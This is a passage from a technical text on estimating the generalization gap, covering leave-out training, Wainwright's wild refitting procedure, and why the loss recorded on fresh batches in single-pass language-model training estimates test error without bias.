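| Small vision transformer | CIFAR, 2 classes | 2,000 | 0.529 | 0.546 |

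Four of the six estimates are within 5% of the measured loss, and the other two are 15–20% too high. This accuracy comes from leave-out training, not from the differential equation. The definition of $c(t)$ contains $\Delta(t)$, so we cannot calculate one without the other, and both require the extra training runs. The equation explains how the gap arises but doesn't reduce the computation needed to estimate it. Yang and Chaudhari's link between $\Delta$ and the expected gap also assumes that more data never raises the expected test error, which is false for minimum-norm least squares as $n$ approaches $p$ from below.

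An experiment by Yang and Chaudhari shows why no correction that depends only on the network's size can work. They trained the same network to separate even from odd digits on 2,000 examples, once with the true labels and once with random ones, until the fit was equally close. The gap was 0.118 with the true labels and 1.372 with the random ones. They write the gap $\Delta$ as a quadratic form in the network's initial errors, with a matrix that depends on the whole course of training. The 5% of directions that contribute least to the gap contained 87% of the initial error with the true labels, but only 8% with the random ones.

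### Wild refitting

Training a hundred extra networks is often too expensive. Wainwright (2025), in *Wild refitting for black box prediction*, needs one extra fit and no knowledge of how the fitting method works. The procedure has these steps:

1. Compute residuals $\tilde w_i$ from the fitted model or from some other predictor.
2. Give each residual a random sign $\epsilon_i$, multiply it by a scale $\rho$, and add it to the fitted value $\hat y_i$ to make a new response.
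3. Refit the model to the new responses, which gives fitted values $\hat y_i^\bullet$.
4. Calculate $\frac1n\sum_i\epsilon_i\tilde w_i(\hat y_i^\bullet-\hat y_i)$.

The result measures how closely the method follows noise that we added. With a suitable $\rho$, twice this value is, with high probability, an upper bound on the fixed-X gap of the particular model we fitted. The noise variance may differ between observations.

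Applying the procedure to least squares shows how large $\rho$ must be. If we use the model's own residuals and $\rho=1$, twice the result has average $\frac2n\sum_ih_ir_i^2$ over the random signs. This is Takeuchi's correction, which is too small. When all leverages are equal and the linear model is correct, we need $\rho=1/(1-p/n)$ to get the right average, which is a factor of 2 at $p=n/2$. This amounts to dividing by one minus the leverage, which again fails at an exact fit.

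Wainwright avoids the problem by allowing the residuals to come from another predictor. An interpolating model fits the new responses exactly, so with $\rho=1$ the result is the average of $\tilde w_i^2$. If the other predictor is close to the true function, this average is about $\sigma^2$, and doubling it gives about the correct fixed-X gap of $2\sigma^2$. We still need a separate, good predictor to estimate the noise level, and the fixed-X gap is the same for every interpolating model.

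Wainwright compared two smoothing methods in a simulation with functions ranging from steps to smooth curves, at values of $\rho$ between 1.0 and 1.4. The estimates correctly showed one method improving and the other getting worse as the function became smoother. Wainwright also applied the procedure to image restoration with deep networks. The main theory covers constrained least squares when the fitted values are stable under changes in the responses, a condition that neural-network training does not generally meet.

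### Training on each observation once

Much language-model training avoids the gap by using most of its text only once. At each step, the program takes a fresh batch of text, records the current model's loss on it, and then updates the model. When it records the loss, the parameters $\theta_t$ do not yet depend on the batch. If $z$ is an observation in that batch, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(z,\theta_t)\mid\theta_t\big]=R(\theta_t),$$

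where $R$ is the test error. The recorded loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the current model's test error, however many parameters the model has. People call a plot of these values the training loss, but it is not a training error in the sense used so far, because each value comes from a model that has not seen the data in question. No correction is necessary.

This requires the batches to be independent draws from the distribution we care about. If a passage appears twice in the text, it is no longer new to the model the second time. The average of all recorded losses also differs from the final model's test error, because it includes the losses of earlier models during training, most of which were worse if the loss was falling.

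The loss on a batch depends on whether we record it before or after the model is updated on that batch. Suppose we take one gradient step of size $\eta$ on a batch of $B$ observations. To first order, the step lowers the loss on that batch by an average of $\eta\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/B$ more than it lowers the test error, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the gradients. A loss recorded after the update would include this difference.

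The gap returns when training goes through the same data more than once. Suppose we go through the ten measurements with noise variance 1 in a fixed order, each time moving the estimate $m$ a tenth of the way towards the next measurement. The gap between the test error and the recorded loss is twice the covariance between $m$ and the next measurement. This is zero during the first pass. In the second pass, $m$ still contains the next measurement with weight $0.1\times0.9^9=0.039$, so the gap is 0.077. It rises to 0.104 in the third pass and approaches 0.119 with further passes. The recorded loss drops at the start of the second pass without any matching improvement on new data.

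The model fits noise even in a single pass. After the first pass, the final estimate's error on all ten measurements is an ordinary training error, and it is 0.130 below the test error on average. Only the losses recorded before each update are free of this downward bias.

The change between passes can be much larger in an overparameterised model. One example is linear regression with so many independent inputs of equal variance that the training input vectors are almost perpendicular. The coefficients start at zero, and each update changes them just enough to fit the current observation exactly. Later updates hardly affect that fit because their input vectors are almost perpendicular to the current one. In the first pass, the recorded loss averages about $\sigma^2+b^2$, where $b^2$ is the signal variance, and this matches the test error. In the second pass, the recorded loss is almost zero,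 but the test error is still about $\sigma^2+b^2$.
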